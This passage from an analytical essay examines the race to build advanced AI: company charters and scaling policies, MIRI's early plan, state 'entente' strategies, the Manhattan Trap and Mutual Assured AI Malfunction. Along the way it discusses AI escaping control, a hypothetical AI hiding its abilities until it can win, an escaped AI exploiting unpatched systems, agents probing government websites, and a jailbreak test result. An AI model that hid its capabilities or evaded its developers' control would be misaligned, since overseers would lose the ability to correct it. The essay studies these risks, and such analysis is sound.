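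The founders had heard the many-developers argument used against them. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name the archive leaves out, warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that the worry concerned a sudden takeoff, in which open research would help an unscrupulous group with a great deal of hardware build an unsafe AI. He said OpenAI would therefore share less as it got closer to building AI, but he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. He did not address how OpenAI's existence would affect DeepMind.

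### The promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for safety. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

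In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this is a promise of zero enmity towards one kind of rival. A company that would not mind such a rival winning has no reason to cut its own precautions, and a rival that believed the promise could slow down without fearing it would lose its lead to OpenAI.

The promise has gaps, however. OpenAI itself would judge which projects were value-aligned, at a time when it had more to lose than ever. It would also have to estimate the progress of a competitor that might be keeping its best work secret. In 2018 the most likely candidate was DeepMind, and Musk had helped found OpenAI because he did not trust DeepMind. By 2026 OpenAI had several close rivals, and it was unclear which one it should assist.

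OpenAI's Charter also commits the company to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Under this policy, the argument for joining the race is also an argument for never falling behind. A company that follows it will have raised money, hired staff and made promises to customers, all of which make it harder to stop.

In April 2026 Altman published a new statement of OpenAI's principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that the company would no longer step aside for a competitor, because the new document doesn't mention doing so. But the omission doesn't cancel the promise in OpenAI's Charter, which was still on the company's website in June with that clause included. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". He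 expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. A large company would find it easier to accept a joint pause of this kind than to step aside for a competitor, but Altman doesn't name any event that would start one.

That month, Desmarais reports, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. Critch had described frightened competitors in much the same way, and in 2015 Altman had proposed to deal with the problem by building AGI before Google did.

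### Anthropic's reasons for working at the frontier

Anthropic's founders included researchers who had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) does not claim that the company must build AGI first. It argues that useful safety research requires the largest models, for four reasons:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
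- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from its own criticism of its answers according to written principles.
- Researchers need to know how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

The argument that "others will do it anyway" appears in only one passage. Anthropic says it might prefer the change to take centuries, but it has to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". If others will build large models anyway, a cautious group that stays behind can only study outdated systems while others release newer ones. Otherwise, the four reasons would support building large models slowly, or waiting until researchers understood small ones.

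Anthropic acknowledged that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It wrote that it must make every effort to prevent this, and that it generally did not publish work that makes models more capable. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for research, and began to release Claude once the gap between that model and the best public systems had narrowed. Waiting was real restraint, since Anthropic gave up months in a new market. But it stopped waiting partly because other companies had gone ahead, and any company can justify a release the same way.

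The case for joining the race to do safety research has become somewhat weaker, because by 2026 outsiders could study the inner workings of open-weight models far more capable than any model from 2023. They still could not examine a new closed model before its release, when a warning is most useful, unless the developer let them.

In *Anthropic*, his notes on the document, Matuschak identifies a more basic omission. He writes that the founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself would all face enormous incentives to go faster, and that a claim to resist them needs much more justification than Anthropic gave. He also found no explanation of how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, or why they would pay attention to its published safety work.

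### What a careful newcomer does to the total risk

The usual defence of joining the race is that less careful companies would otherwise win it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises Scott Alexander's version, in which criticism from people worried about safety mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones win.

Suppose again that five developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and that a more careful newcomer has a 1% chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what anyone making this defence has to establish.

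| What the newcomer does | Catastrophe risk over five years |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 40% |
| Takes the place of one of the five | 37% |
| Becomes a sixth developer and changes nobody else | 43% |
| Becomes a sixth developer and lowers the others' yearly risk to 1.8% | 40% |
| Becomes a sixth developer and raises the others' yearly risk to 2.2% | 45% |

The newcomer helps if it attracts researchers, money and customers that would otherwise have gone to a less careful company. If it is an additional competitor, it has to be careful itself and also make the other five about a tenth safer to keep the total risk from rising. The table also leaves out the possibility that a sixth developer may bring forward the year in which anyone can build a dangerous system.

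An early critique, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that OpenAI was likely to do harm. In its account, DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work before doing something dangerous. OpenAI took away that margin, and by publishing its results it helped other groups that might care less about safety. If each company trusts itself more than its rival, each may release an AI it is unsure of because it expects the other to release something worse.

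The essay also argued that OpenAI would draw away money and attention even if current research had nothing to do with superintelligence. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety work, had just given OpenAI its largest grant ever, more than its recent grants to MIRI and three other AI safety groups combined. A commenter added the "unilateralist's curse", the idea that when many people could each take a risky step alone and nobody has, whoever finally takes it has probably overestimated the benefits.

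DeepMind did lose its long lead, as the critique warned. No one can know what would have happened if Altman had not sent his email, but DeepMind might have lost its lead even without OpenAI, since Facebook and others were also hiring AI researchers at very high salaries.

Defenders of this strategy can point to signs that it has influenced other companies' safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. Within about eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. These policies are better evidence for the strategy than good intentions, but the companies were also under pressure from governments, and a published framework does not show that a model became safer.

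A dispute in early 2026 supports both readings. According to Desmarais, Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 28 February OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War, so Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI out of the government's hands. But some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude. By April investors valued Anthropic at $800 billion, about as much as OpenAI, so refusing hurt the company far less than the race argument would lead one to expect.

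### Did MIRI's early plan start the race?

Some critics trace the race to MIRI itself. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose mission was to create a "Friendly" AI, the older term for an aligned one. In a 2011 video, Yudkowsky gave the organisation's core reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

By 2013 the plan was less definite. MIRI's new bylaws said it would build such an AI "as necessary". In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said the successful project did not have to be "in MIRI's basement", but would need far more concern for safety than any existing project showed. He had little hope of handing safety results to another project that was about to destroy the world.

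Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues that the plan was bad even on the evidence of the time. Wei Dai, who had opposed it since 2004, gives five reasons:

1. MIRI would have relied on its own new and controversial philosophy of what is good.
2. A small team could not find every hidden safety problem. If it was cautious enough to realise this, it would never launch its AI and the plan would be pointless, and if it launched anyway, it would be reckless.
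3. A small group would at some point have had the power to change or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted the group if they had known about it, so it would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
5. The plan "predictably inspired others" to join the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and drowned out calls for a pause.

To support the fifth reason, Dai cites Shane Legg, who heard about the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Yudkowsky also introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

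The first person to reply, who said he was partly playing devil's advocate, distinguished MIRI's plan to build an AI from its public talk about how powerful AI would be. He doubted that DeepMind's founders had been trying to beat MIRI, since they probably expected MIRI to fail and used very different methods. He thought MIRI's public talk had probably brought superintelligence closer, though it had also helped create the field of alignment.

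The record of OpenAI's founding supports this distinction. Altman's email names Google as the competitor to beat. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* recounts that Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments persuaded Musk to worry about AI. He hoped a colony on Mars would be a refuge until Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told him that an AI would follow people there. So the warnings helped create a new competitor, even though nobody was racing against MIRI. Anyone who warns that an invention could dominate the world also tells ambitious people what they could gain by inventing it. In the 2026 blog post *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj wonders whether effective altruism, a movement that took AI risk seriously early on, helped to build the technology by being right about it.

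Other participants defended the plan itself. One wrote that listing its faults was pointless because its supporters had always known it was very bad and believed every alternative was worse. Dai's alternative was to delay AI and meanwhile use embryo selection or cloning to produce many more geniuses who could work on the problem. The reply was that existing geniuses had done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, and that more of them would probably speed up both.

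A researcher who had signed a public statement against building superintelligence said that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone is going to do it anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided one really knows how to align it. Dai replied that a small, secretive team in a hurry could not know this, and gave the example of cryptographers who published proofs that a system was secure, invited everyone to attack it, and learned years later that one of their assumptions was wrong. The researcher thought this argument was too strong, since careful experts do produce systems that are probably secure.

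The analogy supports Dai here, because experts earn that confidence through years of public attack, and a project racing to be first lacks both the time and the public scrutiny. The researcher's condition is also much stricter than the companies' reasoning, since Altman proposed starting without a solution to alignment and Anthropic joined the race in order to look for one.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

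The race argument also appears in the rules meant to restrain the companies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they need. Since April 2025 it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the other developer's.

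The argument that others will build it anyway makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to provide it. The argument makes much less sense for the danger that an AI will escape its developers' control, because a second badly controlled system adds to the risk from the first.

Staying stricter than the rival is also a weak condition if several companies adopt it. Suppose three developers have safeguards of strength 10, 8 and 4 on some scale. The first two could both weaken theirs to 5 and still be stricter than the third, so the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for everyone. Polborn's model has the same result, with cautious players loosening their restrictions until they match the boldest. OpenAI's requirement to check the overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI carries out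 that check itself.

Anthropic's change went further. In 2023 it planned to develop models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards, and its Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

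The lead condition makes the rule depend entirely on what others will do. A company well ahead of its rivals can pause for a while and still lead, but if it is level with them, a pause gives the lead to a rival that may be less careful. Gan's scenario, in which a leader's safety rules raised the world's risk, shows that this is a serious concern. But the rule would seldom require a pause in a close race, and Anthropic would judge its own lead.

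This reasoning overlooks the possibility that a pledge made regardless of what rivals do may lead them to slow down. In the 2026 model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, competitors slow down when a firm convincingly commits to moving slowly, but they have less reason to if it promises to pause only when ahead. There is no clear sign that anyone slowed down while Anthropic's original pledge was in force, though, so the company may have concluded that the pledge put it at a disadvantage without slowing its rivals.

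The new rule also complicates Anthropic's plan for the worst case. If alignment proved practically impossible, the company would "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It can still do that, but people may not take the alarm seriously if the company carries on with its own work.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

By 2026, according to henryaj, the leaders of "basically every frontier lab" were calling for an international agreement to slow or pause development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier favoured a lead for a coalition of democracies. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone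 else.

His rivals answered within days. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk, who by then ran a competing AI company, posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less convinced. He implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and cited Meta's own delay as an example of caution.

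If these statements are sincere, they weaken the claim that others will go ahead whatever happens, because several of the "others" say they would prefer to slow down together. The race is then closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, and its participants need to win less than they need assurance that the others will slow down too. But while nobody is organising a joint slowdown, a chief executive can support one without giving anything up, and saying so even helps to justify continuing in the meantime.

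What companies have done without an agreement is better evidence. Altman's response on evaluators shows that matching rivals can raise standards as well as lower them. OpenAI also paused training of its latest models that month, after its agents had probed government websites, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It did so because of its own systems' behaviour, without waiting for its rivals to stop. A leading developer can evidently stop for a time, although a pause that lasts until new safeguards are ready is much easier to bear than one without an end date.

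Companies have found it harder to agree on pace. On 29 September six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Under the accord the companies supervise themselves, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, a 2026 Associated Press report. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is not legally enforceable. An auditor could make each company's safety claims more believable to the others, which would help with the mistrust behind Altman's 2015 email. But none of the companies has promised to slow down if its rivals do.

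## Winning the race as a coalition of states, and the threat of sabotage

Unlike AI companies, governments can block exports, sign treaties and threaten war. In 2024 two people from the AI industry argued that democratic governments should use these powers to win the race, and then set the terms on which other countries could develop AI.

### A lead that pays for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that the country that leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He expects automated researchers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a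 lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the losing country, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable them.

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. At a dangerous moment, a country two years ahead could delay for six months or move much of its computing power to alignment research, whereas a country two months ahead would have no time for either. By this standard, the average American lead of about seven months is small, because a six-month delay could use up most of it.

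He dismisses seeking a treaty first. He argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world. The arms reductions of the 1980s were stable because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A total ban on nuclear weapons would be unstable, because a country that secretly had a handful could threaten everyone else. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason.

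So he would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. The Americans would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He hopes this would also prevent a desperate attack by the losing side. But China would have to rely on the promise when it could no longer punish the United States for breaking it.

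The argument also depends on timing. Aschenbrenner claimed that AGI could arrive by 2027, but Kannegieter (2024) objected that this claim rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If AGI is much further away, governments have time to try for an agreement before deciding that one is impossible.

### Amodei's entente

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a similar plan, the "entente strategy", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes these benefits as a "sweetener" to persuade autocracies to stop competing.

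According to Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they acted soon. Anthropic is confident mainly because of chips, and cites an analysis in which China's Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power in 2026 as America's Nvidia. It thinks Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting American chips in foreign data centres and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). It wants governments to stop all three.

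Anthropic also argues that a close race discourages careful testing and regulation. It reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but they don't show that a longer American lead would make American companies more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in measures that hold back its Chinese competitors.

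### How far this is a pivotal act

In both the entente and a pivotal act, a trusted group gains a lead in AI and uses it to decide what others may do. The main difference is that under the entente, governments would act through export controls, alliances and bargaining, which they can begin long before anyone has an aligned superintelligence. Nobody has to destroy any hardware, and rivals could in principle agree to the final terms.

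The difference shrinks if a rival refuses those terms. Aschenbrenner's model is the agreement that limited the spread of nuclear weapons, which he says American military power ultimately backed. Amodei's coalition would seek military superiority as well as offer benefits. Both plans therefore rely on an implicit threat of force, and Aschenbrenner and Amodei need to answer Yudkowsky's question to Critch about what the coalition would do to a country that refused.

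A lead over China also leaves much of the many-developers problem unsolved. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be competing inside the coalition, and any of them could build an unaligned AI. A two-year lead would give time for safety only if the American government could make all its companies use it that way.

### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against developing superintelligence, replied to Amodei within weeks. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he called the entente a delusion that harms American national security, regardless of one's view of China. If the United States and China race to AGI, he wrote, "the only winners will be machines". He believes people are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so even the country that built it first would lose control. He proposes that each country restrain its own companies out of self-interest and compete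 using powerful but controllable AI tools instead of AGI.

One reader asked Tegmark whether any circumstances would make him give up on cooperation and support an entente. Another argued that anyone who expects to study a powerful AGI safely in a closed laboratory has a reason to race, because the evidence would help governments decide which treaties to make. This objection would work only if the laboratory could contain the AGI, which Tegmark doubts.

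In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei replied to proposals of this kind that if all companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that he saw no way to convince them otherwise. Tegmark has described people who reason like this as a camp within AI safety that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it thinks superintelligence is inevitable.

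*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely, because telling governments that national survival is at stake encourages them to take extraordinary measures to defend themselves. Critch makes a similar complaint about pivotal acts, but here the audience is a foreign government, since Chinese officials can also read American essays about dominating China.

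Others distrust the coalition itself. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, accused Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while his company supplied the American military under an aggressive president. Amodei shares part of this worry. According to The Decoder, he demands in his 2026 essay that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he warns of too few "fingers on the button". These limits would have to bind the same governments his strategy would strengthen.

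### The Manhattan trap

In December 2024, after a US congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, tried to refute the case for racing on its own terms. They accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and argue that the same assumptions make a race disastrous:

1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
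2. Governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.
3. A rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack to stop it.
4. If the project succeeded, the Americans might lose control of a system that could defeat every army in the world, including their own.
5. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.
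6. Both countries would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so.

The argument is strongest against Aschenbrenner, who explicitly asserts the first step. Katzke and Futerman say that such an advantage requires a very sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up or interfere during a gradual rise. Anthropic's 2026 position is less exposed, because Anthropic describes AI competition as a continuing contest for advantage with no finish line. Katzke and Futerman treat that as a different policy from racing to superintelligence. But Anthropic also wants an "overwhelming" American advantage that deters aggression, and Chinese planners may not find the distinction reassuring.

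Katzke and Futerman argue that if China does not understand the importance of superintelligence, the United States has no rival to race against. This leaves out the case Aschenbrenner fears, in which China does not understand it yet but later will. On his assumptions, an early lead would protect the United States once China began to race, and the United States could build part of that lead before China saw any reason to attack. How long this would work depends partly on how openly Americans discuss their plans.

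Once China does understand, according to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid the danger of attack in only two ways. It could keep its project secret, which they consider unlikely because a project on this scale needs huge data centres, a great deal of power and many researchers. Or the race could be so close that China believed it had a good chance of winning, but then the United States would lose the time for safety that its lead was supposed to provide. The most damaging part of their argument is that a long lead, which gives the leader time to be careful, also gives the follower a stronger motive for sabotage and more time to carry it out.

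Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American research, it keeps pace and the lead disappears. If it can't, it has more reason to use force. The dilemma is less stark in practice, because a follower can steal enough to keep hoping to catch up without doing so. The Soviet Union, for example, stole secrets from the Manhattan Project and did not attack it.

It is uncertain whether a government would attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly went to war. They also suggest that a state might choose a limited strike or a cyberattack, hoping the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. The precedents are mixed, since Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s and decided against it. Neither Iraq nor China could have retaliated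 with nuclear weapons at the time, whereas the United States and China both could today.

Katzke and Futerman argue, without estimating a probability, that loss of control is a greater danger if AI can give its developers a decisive advantage. Such an AI has to be powerful enough to defeat everyone, so its developers could not overpower it after a mistake. It also has to improve very fast, so they would have little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. Aschenbrenner agrees that this period would be extremely dangerous, which is why he wants a lead that leaves time for safety work. He and Katzke and Futerman disagree about whether the United States could get such a lead without a war or a theft.

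The fifth step is more convincing as a warning than as a prediction. Davidson and colleagues gave similar reasons to fear a coup by whoever controls the strongest AI, but they also proposed safeguards. Katzke and Futerman reply that a race undermines such safeguards, because the project has to be fast and secret. Their reply is strongest for a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, and weaker for companies that release their models to the public.

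### How much trust would restraint need?

The sixth step makes the race a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore races, because racing carries a 10% risk and waiting carries a 20% risk.

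The United States would do better to wait if inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Even without inspections, waiting would be better if the risk of war from racing were high enough. For example, if racing also carried a 15% chance of a disastrous war, its total risk would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5%, which is higher than the risk of waiting.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that treaty inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough, because racing is so dangerous that a state needs only moderate confidence that its rival will comply. This holds for a government that shares their view of the danger. If a government's advisers put the risk of losing control at 1% and said that China would not attack, inspections would have to bring the chance of a secret Chinese project below 1%. The case for cooperation therefore depends on persuading leaders that superintelligence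 is dangerous, even though Katzke and Futerman hoped to avoid taking a position on how likely loss of control is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

Inspections can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research finding that arms control works best when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is not yet part of the ordinary economy. General AI meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody would yet depend on its product.

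They note in a footnote that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia, so inspectors who counted only data centres in China would miss some of China's capacity. Companies may also train a dangerous system in the same buildings as their next commercial model.

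### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Katzke and Futerman treat the threat of sabotage as a reason not to race. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues that the threat could keep the peace. Its authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, and if every state knows this, none has much to gain by trying.

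They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. They argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Their wider strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors and using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

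Sabotage could take milder or harsher forms, which Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange as an escalation ladder. In general terms, its rungs are:

- spying, to find out what a rival is building
- covert sabotage, such as a hidden cyberattack that spoils a training run
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
- physical attacks on data centres

A state would start with the mildest measure that might work and escalate only if the rival carried on. The threat of harsher measures is supposed to make the milder ones sufficient.

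Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage expires once a rival's AI is strong enough to defend itself. Nuclear deterrence differs because a submarine that survives an attack can still retaliate. A state relying on sabotage therefore has to notice the rival's bid, decide what to do and succeed before the AI can defend itself.

This makes detection the most serious problem. Suppose an AI project needs six months to go from roughly human ability to dominance, and a rival needs two months to notice and two more to agree on a response. The rival then has two months left to act. If the project needs only three months, the threat fails because the rival would still be agreeing on a response when the project finished. So MAIM is least reliable during a very fast takeoff, which is when a bid for dominance would be most likely to succeed.

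False alarms are also dangerous, as they would be for Critch's network of emitters. Suppose 5% of the projects a government watches are real bids for dominance, and its intelligence service recognises 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Of every 1,000 projects, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two alarms in three would be false. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose inspections, partly by AI systems, that would confirm what a project is doing without exposing its secrets. Inspections would help, but they need some of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace.

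It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI systems that improve AI with little human involvement, which could produce a sudden leap. But a company does not cross that threshold on a particular day. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the strongest models increasingly do AI research themselves, and no state has announced how much of this it would tolerate. A defender of MAIM can answer that a vague threshold also deters, because nobody knows how close to it is safe. But vagueness also makes a government more likely to cross the threshold without realising it.

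The threat of sabotage might even provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Aschenbrenner had already warned of strong incentives to disable an enemy's data centres before the enemy pulled irreversibly ahead. A state that expects sabotage may strike first, or it may hide, bury or scatter its data centres, which would make inspections harder. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means and to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. These measures would limit the damage from a crisis but would not remove the advantage of acting early, since the threat of sabotage becomes less useful each month that a rival's project advances.

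The threat of sabotage could slow the race or speed it up. A country that expects others to destroy its lead should have less incentive to race. But a state that fears sabotage may hurry through the period when it is vulnerable, and attacks between rivals would raise what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. MAIM also covers only bids for dominance that rivals can recognise. A company that built an unaligned AI by accident, while trying only to sell a better product, might never trigger it.

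### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down, and the American and Chinese governments had begun to talk about AI. Their negotiators discussed it in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit later that month on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also set up what the Americans call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China called the dialogue an "important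 pathway" for advancing AI.

Despite its name, the dialogue is not specifically about systems far beyond human ability, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that in November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two sides would try to prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. He added that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

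An incident channel could make sabotage less likely to end in war. If a Chinese data centre failed, or an escaped AI attacked American networks, officials could ask each other what had happened before they retaliated. This matters most if an AI race raises the chance that a crisis over Taiwan turns into a war, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns. But sharing ways to test models does not let either side check what the other is building. So far the dialogue has produced neither a limit on development nor the verification that Katzke and Futerman want.

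Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. At the summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good", though he said it had some bad elements and needed watching. His administration continued to restrict China's access to the best chips while licensing some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors.

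These talks don't prove either side right in the dispute over racing. Anthropic had written that talks on safety would go best if the United States had a large lead, but these began while the lead was still small. Tegmark, as well as Katzke and Futerman, had argued that the two governments could find a common interest, but neither government has agreed to give anything up. On 22 November, Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the risk of losing control of superintelligence, in which he called on researchers to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

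## Could safe AI systems defend the world against unsafe ones?

A ban on superintelligence works only if governments enforce it everywhere. Another answer to the many-developers problem is to assume that some developers will make mistakes and use safe AI systems to keep those mistakes from becoming catastrophes. Paul Christiano argued for this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided because the risk can fall a great deal without any single act being decisive.

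### Lowering the risk a little at a time

Christiano lists three ways in which aligned AI systems can help:

- They can advance alignment research, which gives every developer better methods to use.
- They can demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous.
- They can use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

"Free energy" here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet. An AI that escaped from its developers might break into computers through flaws nobody has fixed, or earn money by doing work that no other machine can do. If safe AI systems had already fixed the flaws and were competing for the work, the escaped AI would find fewer ways in and earn less, even if nobody knew it had escaped.

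Yudkowsky objects that small measures only postpone the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 4% a year. If it stays at 4%, the chance of a catastrophe within fifty years is about 87%. If safe AI systems cut the yearly risk by a quarter every year, the total chance never exceeds about 15%, however long the period. No single improvement is pivotal by Arbital's standard, since the largest lowers the yearly risk by one percentage point. But about three quarters of the 15% comes from the first five years, so improvements that start late do much less good.

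Christiano's argument also depends on AI becoming useful before it becomes overwhelming. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities until it can win. Christiano replies that developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back, so people will see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can design molecular machines. He expects that by the time AI doubles the speed of AI research overall, it will also be greatly speeding up alignment research. People could use its results without trusting it completely, because in most fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

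Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that faster research does not guarantee that anyone will solve alignment, and that AI may transform the world beyond recognition within years, or even months, of first having a large effect on it. He also agrees that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control of its future if an incredibly powerful unaligned AI were already running in a server farm. His plan therefore requires safe systems to stay close enough to the most capable ones that no unaligned AI ever gets that far ahead.

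### The deployment problem

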